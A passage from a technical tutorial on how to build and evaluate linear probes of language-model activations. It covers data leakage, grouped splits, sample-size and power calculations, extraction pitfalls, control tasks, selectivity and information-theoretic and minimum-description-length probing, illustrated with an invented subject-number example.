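With 100 subject nouns and five frames per noun ("to the cabinet" is a frame), this gives the 2,000 invented openings. The second noun's number gives no information about the first's, so a rule that uses only the last noun's number scores exactly 50%, far less than a last-word rule scored on Wang and colleagues' natural sentences. Even so, if the tokenizer keeps "key" whole but splits some plurals in two, plural openings will be longer on average, and the token's position will partly reveal the label. The researcher should therefore use only nouns that are a single token in both forms, and recheck this for every new model.

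A convenient subset can have a different class balance from the full dataset. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 67% of a default sample of 2,000 examples belonged to one class, compared with 45% of the full data, because the data file wasn't in random order. As a result, always giving the most common answer scored much higher than it would have on a representative sample.

When the two classes come from different sources, a probe may detect the source rather than the labelled property. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a probe on captions whose AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once both classes had the same formatting. The project's rule is to treat any near-perfect score as a sign of leakage until proven otherwise. It also recommends looking at the features that best separate the classes after balancing. This check would have exposed a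 moderator bot's standard message in the project's creative-writing data.

### Keeping related examples together

If the researcher splits the 2,000 openings at random, "The key to the cabinet" may land in the training set and "The key to the cabinets" in the test set. The probe can then get the second right by memorizing the first. This is leakage, meaning that information about particular test examples reaches the probe through the training data.

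Leakage usually raises scores, but with matched pairs it can lower them. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, used pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. After a random split, held-out accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far worse than guessing, because many test examples closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping both texts in each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 0.56.

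Leakage can also change which method looks best. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested two ways of detecting false answers to questions about scientists. With a random split, their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.917 and 0.904. When no scientist appeared in both training and test data, the first method still scored 0.908, but the second, a small neural network, fell to 0.765. The two evaluations also averaged over different numbers of test sets, which may explain part of the drop. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, keeping all examples from the same question together changed accuracy by less than two points. Researchers should always use a grouped split, because it takes almost no extra work and it is hard to predict how much leakage a dataset will have.

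In the extreme case, the training and test data contain exact duplicates. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports AUROCs close to 1 in control conditions designed to contain no signal, because identical activations had ended up in both sets. This can easily happen in left-to-right models, where later words don't affect earlier activations. "The key to the cabinet is lost" and "The key to the cabinet is old" have the same activation at "cabinet", so they count as one example for a probe at that word.

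In the running example, the researcher divides the nouns before writing any openings. Eighty subject nouns, each in both forms, give 1,600 training openings, and the other 20 give 400 test openings. The test openings also use their own frames, so "cabinet" never appears in both sets. For a dataset that will grow, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends assigning each group to training or test by a hash, a fixed calculation on its name. A random shuffle with a saved seed changes the split when someone adds an example, so old test items can move into the training set unnoticed. With only 100 nouns, saving the two lists works just as well.

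### How many examples are enough

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimate the sample size needed to compare two probing set-ups, such as the same probe on two models. The researcher runs a small pilot, which gives scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, and asks for enough training data to keep each score within $B = |R_1 - R_2|/2$ of the best that its kind of probe could achieve. A standard result from learning theory then gives

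$$n = \frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{B^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of different probes the procedure could produce, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of being wrong, which Zhu and colleagues set at $10^{-8}$. For activations with $D$ dimensions and weights stored in 32 bits, they use $|\mathcal{F}| = 2^{32}(D+1)$. With 2,048 dimensions and a hypothetical pilot gap of 10 percentage points, the formula gives about 39,000 training examples.

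That number is only a rule of thumb. A probe with $D+1$ weights, each with $2^{32}$ possible values, has $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ possible settings, far more than $2^{32}(D+1)$. With the full count, the same formula gives about 36 million examples. Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that even the smaller figure is usually larger than necessary. In their experiments, 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough to distinguish BERT from a version fine-tuned on scrambled text, a difference of roughly 13 points. The formula gave between 17,000 and 50,000 training examples for that comparison, depending on the pilot. For the smaller difference between BERT and static word embeddings, it gave between about 158,000 and 4.6 million, because it divides by the square of the difference, which was small and noisy.

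Their method for checking the recommendations is more useful. It estimates power, the probability of detecting a real difference, by repeatedly drawing test sets from the available data and running McNemar's test on each. This test uses only the examples on which the two probes disagree. If the first probe alone is right on $n_{10}$ examples and the second alone on $n_{01}$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}.$$

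As an invented example, suppose the layer-10 probe scores 91%, a baseline scores 85%, and exactly one of them is right on 14% of openings. Detecting that gap with the conventional power of 0.8 takes about 300 test openings. A gap of 3 points would take about 1,200, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of openings needed.

These calculations treat the openings as independent, but the 400 test openings use only 20 subject nouns, and a probe that fails on one "key" opening may well fail on the others. If errors on the same noun have a correlation of 0.1 (also an invented figure), 400 openings carry about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the 95% margin around 91% grows from about ±2.8 points to ±4.8. Writing fewer openings about more nouns would be better. To compute the margin, the researcher can resample nouns rather than individual openings, as Kirin does with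 questions.

### Extracting the activations

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) is a good example of how to describe this step, because someone else could rebuild the probe from its description. It specifies that the probe reads the residual stream as it enters layer 15, at the token for a box's letter, in a single pass through the model. It also lists the scaling, the penalty and the number of prompts, and it repeats the experiment eight times with new prompts.

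A commit hash identifies the exact version of a model's weights and tokenizer, which the model's name alone can't do because a repository can contain many checkpoints and its owner can replace files. Chat models expect a template, a set of special markers around each message, while base models such as Pythia need none. The template may already include the marker for the beginning of the text, and the tokenizer may add a second one. Yen found this subtle bug in an earlier version of the pipeline and warns that it can change a study's conclusions. Printing the token list for a few examples is enough to catch it.

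The research question often determines which token position to probe. In the running example, it is the last token before the verb. It is easy to pick the wrong position in a batch, because software pads shorter sentences to equal length. If the padding is on the right, the final position of most sentences holds a padding token. The example code in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) avoids this by padding on the left.

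For properties of a whole text, such as its sentiment, the researcher can use one token or pool several. The evidence doesn't favour a single method:

- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on the last token and then scored texts in different ways. Taking the highest score over all tokens was worse in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC, while averaging made little difference for sentiment. The study didn't train probes on pooled tokens, so it shows only that a probe trained at one position may do badly at others.
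- In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), averaging over the response was about as good as using its last token on familiar data, and better on new kinds of data.
- *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) got its best results at the marker that ends the user's turn in a Gemma model, but at the last token before the reply in a Qwen model.
- In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), last-token probes worked at middle to late layers in five models but were near chance at most layers of a sixth, so the study also reports averages over all tokens for that model.

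A position that works in one model may therefore fail in another, and the researcher should choose the position using training data or a separate model.

Layer numbers are easy to get wrong because software usually counts from zero. In the notation used earlier, $h_{10}$ is the activation after the tenth layer. Hugging Face's Transformers library, the standard software for running open models, returns a list in which entry 0 is the initial lookup and entry 10 is $h_{10}$. But the tenth layer has index 9, so a researcher who attaches code to "layer 10" gets $h_{11}$. The last entry in the list may also be on a different scale. Yen found that the library had already applied the model's final normalization to it, and the average vector length fell from 393 at the second-to-last entry to 273 at the last. Sorting layer names alphabetically can also put them in the wrong order, with "layer 10"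 before "layer 2". According to *The Reference Matters* (2026), a published comparison of probes on network weights used a range of "intermediate" layers numbered in alphabetical order, not in the order the network runs them.

Finally, the researcher should record the numerical precision. Sixteen-bit numbers save memory but round the activations slightly, and four-bit compression, which Yen used to fit a 7-billion-parameter model, changes the weights. The running example uses a model with one billion parameters, which fits on almost any graphics card at 32 bits and so doesn't need compression.

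### Tools for reading activations

The simplest tool is a PyTorch hook, a short function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and saves its output. Two libraries make this easier. TransformerLens rebuilds each supported model in its own code, so every model has the same layout and names for its parts. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face model and lets the researcher read or change any value inside it. According to *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), rebuilding a model can introduce small numerical differences, while using the original means handling different names in every model family and changes in the underlying library.

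One such change came with version 4.54 of Transformers, when Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain array of activations instead of a tuple (a list-like container) with the array as its first item. Code that took the first item had been getting the activations for a whole batch of sentences. After the update, it got only those for the first sentence, often without an error message. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The nnterp library, which adds uniform names on top of NNsight, caught the change on the first day because it checks each model when the model loads, including whether the outputs have the right shape.

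TransformerLens can also, by design, return activations that differ from the original model's. Its original loader adds a beginning-of-text marker by default, which Pythia's own tokenizer doesn't do. It also adjusts the weights in ways that preserve the model's predictions but change the residual stream. A probe trained on activations from one tool may therefore fail on activations from the other. Before using either tool, the researcher should run ten sentences through it and the original model and compare the activations.

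### How extraction can move the best layer

Some properties belong to a word, such as how common it is or how pleasant people find it. The researcher then has to decide what text to put the word in. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested how much this decision matters, using 58 word properties, most of them based on human ratings or reaction times, and a pool of 9,966 English words. They extracted activations from ten models in three ways:

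- **Isolated:** the word on its own.
- **Template:** the word inside a fixed question about its meaning.
- **Averaged:** the mean of the word's activations in 50 randomly chosen web sentences.

For each combination of property, model, layer and method, they fitted ridge regressions on random sets of 4,000 words and repeated this ten times. Their main score was selectivity, the $R^2$ for the real ratings minus the $R^2$ for shuffled ratings.

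Context helped for every property and raised median selectivity by 0.112. Averaging did best, but the template came close and required far less computation. Context also changed the best layer. Scores for isolated words peaked later and more sharply, while scores for words in context stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through large parts of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff plot the best layers for each model and don't give an average shift, but they describe the effect of the extraction method as comparable to the differences between models. When scores in context are this flat across layers, a little noise can move the peak several layers, so the best layer isn't very meaningful on its own.

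The final layer never had the highest selectivity, but the choice of score affected where the peaks fell. The shuffled ratings gave an $R^2$ between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting it raised every score, evidently by different amounts at different layers. In the five models that read text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the peaks by selectivity and 30% by plain $R^2$. The five left-to-right models all have at least 14 billion parameters, so the comparison is worth repeating on small ones.

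### Fitting the probe without using the test set

Before fitting the probe, the researcher usually standardizes the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come from the training examples alone. Including the test examples often makes little difference, because standardization ignores the labels, but it does much more harm in a step that uses them. For example, if the researcher keeps the 100 dimensions that best separate singular from plural across all the data, a probe can score well even when the activations are pure noise.

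The fitting procedure also needs a penalty on large weights. A logistic probe can usually separate the 1,600 training openings perfectly, and in that case its weights would keep growing without a penalty. In scikit-learn, a common Python library, the setting $C$ is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a higher value means a weaker penalty.

Cross-validation can choose both the layer and the penalty without touching the test set:

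1. Divide the 80 training nouns into five groups of 16.
2. For each layer and penalty, train on four groups and score the fifth, until every group has had a turn.
3. Choose the combination with the highest average score.
4. Refit that probe on all 1,600 training openings.
5. Score the 400 test openings once.

With 16 layers and five penalties, this takes 400 small fits plus the final one. Standardization happens separately inside each fit. Kirin chose the penalty the same way, with answers grouped by question.

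Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the score. Suppose a model has 24 layers and the probe's true accuracy is 85% at every one (invented figures). On 400 test openings, each measured accuracy varies around 85% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If the layers' errors are independent, the best of the 24 scores averages 88.4%. With only 100 test openings, it averages 91.5%. Real layers tend to make the same errors, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, it is about half as large. Cross-validation on the training nouns would also pick a layer that scored well by chance, so that layer's cross-validation score would be too high, but its accuracy on the test openings would still average 85%.

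When examples are scarce, nested cross-validation uses all of them for testing. It holds out each fifth of the data in turn as the test set and repeats the whole selection on the other four fifths. Each round may choose a different layer, so the average score measures the selection procedure, not a probe at layer 10. The running example uses one fixed test set because new openings are easy to write.

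Another way to limit choices is to make them on a different model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) settled the type of probe and the pooling method on Llama 3.3 70B, then reused both on smaller models and chose only the layer again. For the running example, the practice model could be Pythia-410M. Whatever the method, the report should include the scores at all layers. In Yen's study, a probe's AUROC on a new dataset was 0.98 at one layer, 0.53 at another, and 0.63 at a third, which was the layer indicated by accuracy on the original data.

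### What happens when others rerun a study

Reproduction attempts show which details researchers tend to leave out. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) mentions a 2022 attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data, which succeeded for only a quarter of them.

The closest evidence for probing comes from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), in which people and an AI agent reran 30 pieces of interpretability research, 10 by human researchers and 20 by AI agents. More than 90% failed at least one item on a reproducibility checklist, which doesn't by itself mean that their findings were wrong. Common causes were missing packages, models that wouldn't load and arrays of the wrong shape. One human-written repository lacked the code for its probes. In an AI-written project, a correlation of 0.66 became 0.72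 on rerunning, because the original run had used only the first 20 examples and this wasn't reported.

Broader efforts rely on coding agents. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 people used agents to examine 2,226 machine-learning papers. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%, and verified at least one claim in 51%. Missing materials and small-scale tests limited many attempts. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers. The best agent reproduced 41% when the original researchers had released code, data and model weights. Without weights the best rate was 27%, and without code it was 15%. None of the four used a Claude, GPT or Gemini model, so the best current agents would probably do better. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility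 and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.6 reproduced 77% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers on cancer statistics. Problems with the data caused 60% of its failures, and incomplete descriptions of the analysis caused another 11%.

None of these studies gives a separate rate for probing. If the researcher releases everything, a small probing study should be easier to reproduce than most of the work those studies covered, because the model is public and the computation is light.

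### What to release

The main item is a configuration file that contains every setting. The code should read its settings from that file, since otherwise the two can end up with different values. For seven of the papers in RECLAIM, the released files gave a different setting from the paper. The configuration file should include the random seeds and the exact version of every library, since an update like Transformers 4.54 can change the results.

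The release should also include the cached activations. They take up about 280 megabytes at 32 bits for 2,000 openings, with one token per opening and 17 sets of activations per token (the initial lookup and 16 layers). With them, anyone can refit the probes without a graphics card, and the original researcher has a backup. Yen lost the intermediate files from an earlier run and had to regenerate everything. The old probes' AUROCs on the new activations were within 0.03 of their earlier values, but the number of positive examples had changed from 64 to 67.

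One command should rebuild every table from the cached activations, and a second should rebuild the activations from the raw sentences. In RECLAIM, 58 of the 73 successful runs used the original researchers' own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs. Papers with such a script may be easier to reproduce for other reasons, but the script removes a lot of guesswork. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested a more structured release format on 15 papers, and agents' success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 46.0% to 54.5%. Mahale's release goes further than most, with one script that recalculates the main results from the raw output and another that checks every number in the manuscript against the stored results.

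For the running example, the configuration fits in a short table (the data sizes and the chosen layer are invented).

| Step | Setting |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the subject is plural, 0 if singular; nouns with only one form or variable agreement excluded |
| Data | 100 subject nouns × 5 frames × 4 versions = 2,000 openings |
| Split | 80 nouns for training (1,600 openings), 20 for testing (400); separate frames; lists saved |
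| Model | 16 layers, 2,048 numbers per activation; repository, checkpoint and commit hash recorded |
| Input | No chat template, no beginning-of-text marker, padding on the left |
| Token | Last token before the verb; no pooling |
| Layers | $h_1$ to $h_{16}$, before the final normalization |
| Precision | 32-bit, no compression |
| Scaling | Mean and standard deviation from the training examples in each fit |
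| Probe | Logistic regression; $C$ from 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 |
| Selection | Five-fold cross-validation on training nouns; layer 10 chosen |
| Scores | Accuracy and AUROC on the test openings; 95% interval from resampling nouns |
| Release | Configuration file, sentences, activations, seeds, library versions, one command for all tables |

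## How much the probe learns by itself

A fixed pipeline makes a score repeatable, but the score can still come mainly from what the probe learned by itself. For example, a part-of-speech probe can do well by learning from its training labels that "cabinet" is a noun and "the" is an article. In that case, the probe gets only the identity of each word from the model and learns the parts of speech itself.

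### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by training the same kind of probe a second time, on a control task that it can solve only by memorizing words. For parts of speech, the researcher builds the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. Draw a random label for each word, with roughly the same label frequencies as in the real task. "Cabinet" might become an adverb.
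3. Relabel the dataset, giving every occurrence of a word its assigned label, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, and score it on the same test text.

The language model can't have learned these labels, because the researcher made them up afterwards. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

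A high control score means the activations identify words and the probe has enough capacity to memorize a label for each. The probe's score on the real task could then also come from memorization.

A control probe has to guess the labels of words that weren't in its training data. If a share $s$ of the test words also occur in the training data, and guessing has accuracy $c$, the best expected control score is $s + (1-s)c$. In the running example, the test openings use 20 new subject nouns. If the random labels are assigned by subject noun, then $s=0$, and the control score is about 50% however powerful the probe is. This split doesn't need the control task, because memorizing "keys" doesn't help with a noun that wasn't in the training data. But a researcher who subtracts the 50% and reports a selectivity of 41 points learns nothing about memorization. Wang and colleagues had the same problem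 with their token statistics. Their training and test data had no items in common, so the control $R^2$ was negative throughout, and selectivity was higher than the real score.

An informative control needs a second split in which the same nouns appear in training and testing. For example, the researcher can train on four of the five frames for the 80 training nouns and test on the fifth. For the control, each of the 160 noun forms ("key" and "keys" count separately) gets a random label. If the real probe scores 96% and the control probe 74% (invented figures), selectivity is the difference, 22 points. Even a linear probe is likely to score fairly high on this control, because it has 2,048 weights and only 160 noun forms to memorize, each with one of two labels.

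### Linear and nonlinear probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers. The model is long out of date, but the pattern they found still guides the choice of probe. They used 39,832 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech labels. These are the scores, in percent, on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
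| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its advantage on the real task could easily come from memorization. The linear probe also memorized a good deal. Restricting its weight matrix to rank 10, which reduces each activation to ten numbers before the probe predicts a label, barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity by 7 points.

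Penalizing large weights and using less training data also improved selectivity on parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the nonlinear probe's selectivity, to 4.1. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the choice between probes was less clear. The nonlinear probe scored 92.3% and the simpler one 89.0%, but the nonlinear probe scored even higher on the control task, 93.0%.

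Selectivity also ranked ELMo's two layers in the opposite order from accuracy. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, and several earlier studies had also found the first layer slightly better for parts of speech. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The reversal comes mostly from the control task, where accuracy fell by 6 points between the layers, while accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input, so a probe there can rely on word identity more. This weakens the case for the first layer but doesn't prove that the second represents parts of speech better.

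Selectivity can be negative even for a property that the probe decodes, which means that the random control labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every checkpoint of both their Pythia models for two properties: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. This is unsurprising because both properties vary with the sentence, while the control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify. Selectivity still rose steadily during training.

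### Why shuffled labels are a different check

Many recent papers use the name "control task" for plain label shuffling, which gives each *example* a random label. Two occurrences of "cabinet" can then have different labels, so memorizing the training labels doesn't help the probe on the test set. With two balanced labels, a linear probe and a very large neural network should both score about 50%, so the test score can't be used to measure how much a probe memorizes.

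Shuffling the labels provides the null scores for the Monte Carlo p-value. Rerunning the whole pipeline on shuffled labels also exposes steps that wrongly use test labels, and scores that are high only because some answers are common. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe seemed to decode the colour of an object in six models. A prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten, but the task had only about eight colours. The real probe scored 0.824 and the control probe 0.882 in one Llama model, and the control also scored at least as high as the real probe in the other five models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* rejected all six results.

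The two checks are easy to confuse. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs but omits the rule that a word keeps its label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test a random answer letter. Because selectivity is above 25 points, it concludes that its result isn't an artifact of the type of probe. If each question appears only once, no type of probe can beat chance on held-out random letters, so the comparison can't support that conclusion. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, and its control accuracy on one task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.500. A sound pipeline should produce this result whatever the probe's capacity.

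Shuffling labels between examples is the same as relabelling words when every word occurs once. This was the case for Tikhomirova and Wulff, who shuffled ratings between words that each had a single rating.

The formula for selectivity also varies. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, shuffle labels and divide the difference between the real and control scores by the control score. By that formula, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe would have a selectivity of 0.37 instead of 26.0 points. Readers can calculate either version if the researcher reports both accuracies.

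Some properties have no word-level control. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built one for parts of speech in six languages, but not for news topics, because a topic belongs to a whole text. They also left out named entities, which can span several words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't suit its probes for character counts, partly because a single linear layer has little capacity to memorize. However, a linear probe scored 71.2% on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which is a reason to be wary of that part of the argument.

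### Controls for other shortcuts

The same construction works for shortcuts other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the activation from one token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe learned to predict the label from the activation.

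Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by working out an activation's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas designed two controls for this shortcut:

- The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, while preserving the overall share of successes. Its score measures how well the probe can identify positions and memorize a label for each.
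- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so the score measures how much that rate alone helps.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. The origin control scored 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. The probe could thus identify positions to some extent, but this information helped little with the real labels. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar (0.796, 0.599 and 0.532). The real probe beat the within-position control on every task in both models, though by only 0.042 on Qwen's worst task, where the real probe scored 0.524.

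These controls don't rule out another shortcut. Some questions may be easy enough that activations from anywhere in the reasoning recover the answer, so a probe could predict the label by detecting easy questions. Shuffling within a position breaks the link between question and label, so the control probe can't use this shortcut, but the real one can. Computing the AUROC separately within each question would remove it, because the activations compared would all come from a question of the same difficulty.

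In the running example, the probe's most likely shortcut is the noun just before the verb. An origin-style control gives each of these nouns a random label, much as Wang and colleagues did with the last token in their agreement study. A within-noun control shuffles the real labels among openings that end in the same noun. The invented openings balance subject number for every final noun, so a probe should score 50% on this control. In Wang and colleagues' natural sentences, a probe could still score about 85% after the same shuffle, because the last-word rule is that accurate there.

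### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating how much information the activations contain about the property. They therefore reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing, and conclude that the researcher should always use the most accurate probe available.

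Let $T$ be the property and $R$ the activation. The entropy $H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$ measures uncertainty about the property in bits, and equals 1 bit when singular and plural are equally common. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. The mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each activation. But a probe $q$ has an average cross-entropy on new data, $H_q(T \mid R)$, which is the same loss as in training, here measured in bits. It splits into two parts:

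$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid R)\big)\big].$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Suppose a linear probe for subject number has a loss of 0.35 bits and a nonlinear probe has a loss of 0.25 bits (invented figures). The linear probe then implies that the activations contain at least 0.65 bits of information about subject number, and the nonlinear probe implies at least 0.75. Both bounds are valid, but the probe with the lower loss gives the tighter one, and deliberately weakening a probe only loosens its bound. Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between saying that the activations encode the property and saying that the probe has "just learned the task", because a probe can learn the task from the activations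 only if they contain the information.

The same framework implies that perfect probes would give information about language but none about the activations, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. A model computes its activations from the sentence $S$, and no computation on a sentence can add information about its grammar, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. If every sentence also has unique activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so no information is lost and the two quantities are equal. Uniqueness is a mild assumption if one ignores rounding, since exact ties between vectors of real numbers are vanishingly unlikely. In the running example, a perfect probe at the verb position would measure only how well the opening determines the subject's number. The result would be the same at layer 3 and layer 10, and almost certainly in an untrained network too.

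Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Its best solution is a lookup table that returns the training label for known words and the most common label for new ones. Each word in a control task has only one label, whereas real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb). They also see no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing words, since that is a normal part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their large nonlinear probe often mistook singular names ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suggested that less selective probes may represent the model less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe was more accurate overall, so it would mislead researchers less often.

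As a replacement for selectivity, they propose the gain over a control function $c$, which strips the context from an activation and leaves only the word:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

They estimated it for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with different settings and kept the best. One control replaced the word with its fastText vector, a static word embedding. Another started with a random vector for each word and trained it only on the probing data. The table gives the estimated gains in bits.

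| Language | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over learned word vectors | Dependency label, over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
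| Telugu | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five languages, and by at most 8.8% of the total entropy (in Korean). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word alone is nearly enough to determine its part of speech, which makes part-of-speech tagging a poor test of what a model adds. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, context helped in every language, but by at most 12.2% (in English).

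Six of the part-of-speech estimates are negative, although the true gain can never be. In those languages, the BERT probe must have fallen further short of a perfect probe than the fastText probe did. Small datasets can't fully explain this, since Finnish had more than 160,000 training words. So even with 50 attempts per estimate, the results depended partly on how easily a probe could extract the information.

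### Measuring ease of extraction

The usual reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that probing should measure this ease of extraction. A later layer can use only a limited amount of computation to get the subject's number from the activations, so a form that a simple function can read is more useful than one that only a huge network could decode. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal, but note that ease is hard to define and can't be reduced to the number of layers in the probe.

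Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a definition. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations reveal the labels in a simple way, a short message is enough. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, she sends the labels in successive blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots, B_m$. She sends the first block without compression. Both then train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and its predictions compress the next block. With $K$ possible labels, the total length is

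$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{m}\,\sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{k-1}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, $q_{k-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $k$, and $h_j$ and $y_j$ are the activation and label of example $j$. A label to which the probe gave probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.1 costs 3.3.

The table shows this calculation for the 1,600 training openings, in random order, with invented losses. The control task gives each subject noun form a random label.

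| Openings | Training examples so far | Real task, bits per label | Real task, total bits | Control, bits per label | Control, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.45 | 90 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.35 | 140 | 0.85 | 340 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.28 | 224 | 0.70 | 560 |
| Total | | | 614 | | 1,290 |

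Without a probe, the labels would take 1,600 bits to encode. The activations compress the real labels 2.6-fold and the control labels 1.2-fold. The control probe might eventually become almost as accurate as the real one, but it needs many more examples, which makes its code longer.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large nonlinear probe. At layer 0, which gives each word a vector without context, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3%) than on the real one (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But encoding the real labels took only 173 kilobits, compared with 302 for the control labels. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the control task in eight, while the code length was shorter for the real task in all ten. Code length was also more stable across random seeds. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed and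 lower accuracy with another, while the code lengths stayed well apart, at about 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 115 for layer 2. Layer 1 is therefore better than layer 2 by code length, the opposite of the ranking by selectivity.

In *mdl probes* (2020), a blog post about the paper, Voita adds that tuning a probe until it does badly on one control task doesn't guarantee that it will suit any other task. Description length avoids that tuning, though it still depends on the type of probe and the sizes of the blocks. It also requires the probe to produce sensible probabilities. After 100 examples in 2,048 dimensions, a probe with a weak penalty can give high probability to wrong labels and push the total above 1,600 bits. The researcher should choose the penalty anew for each block by cross-validation on the labels already sent.

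### When the control task misleads

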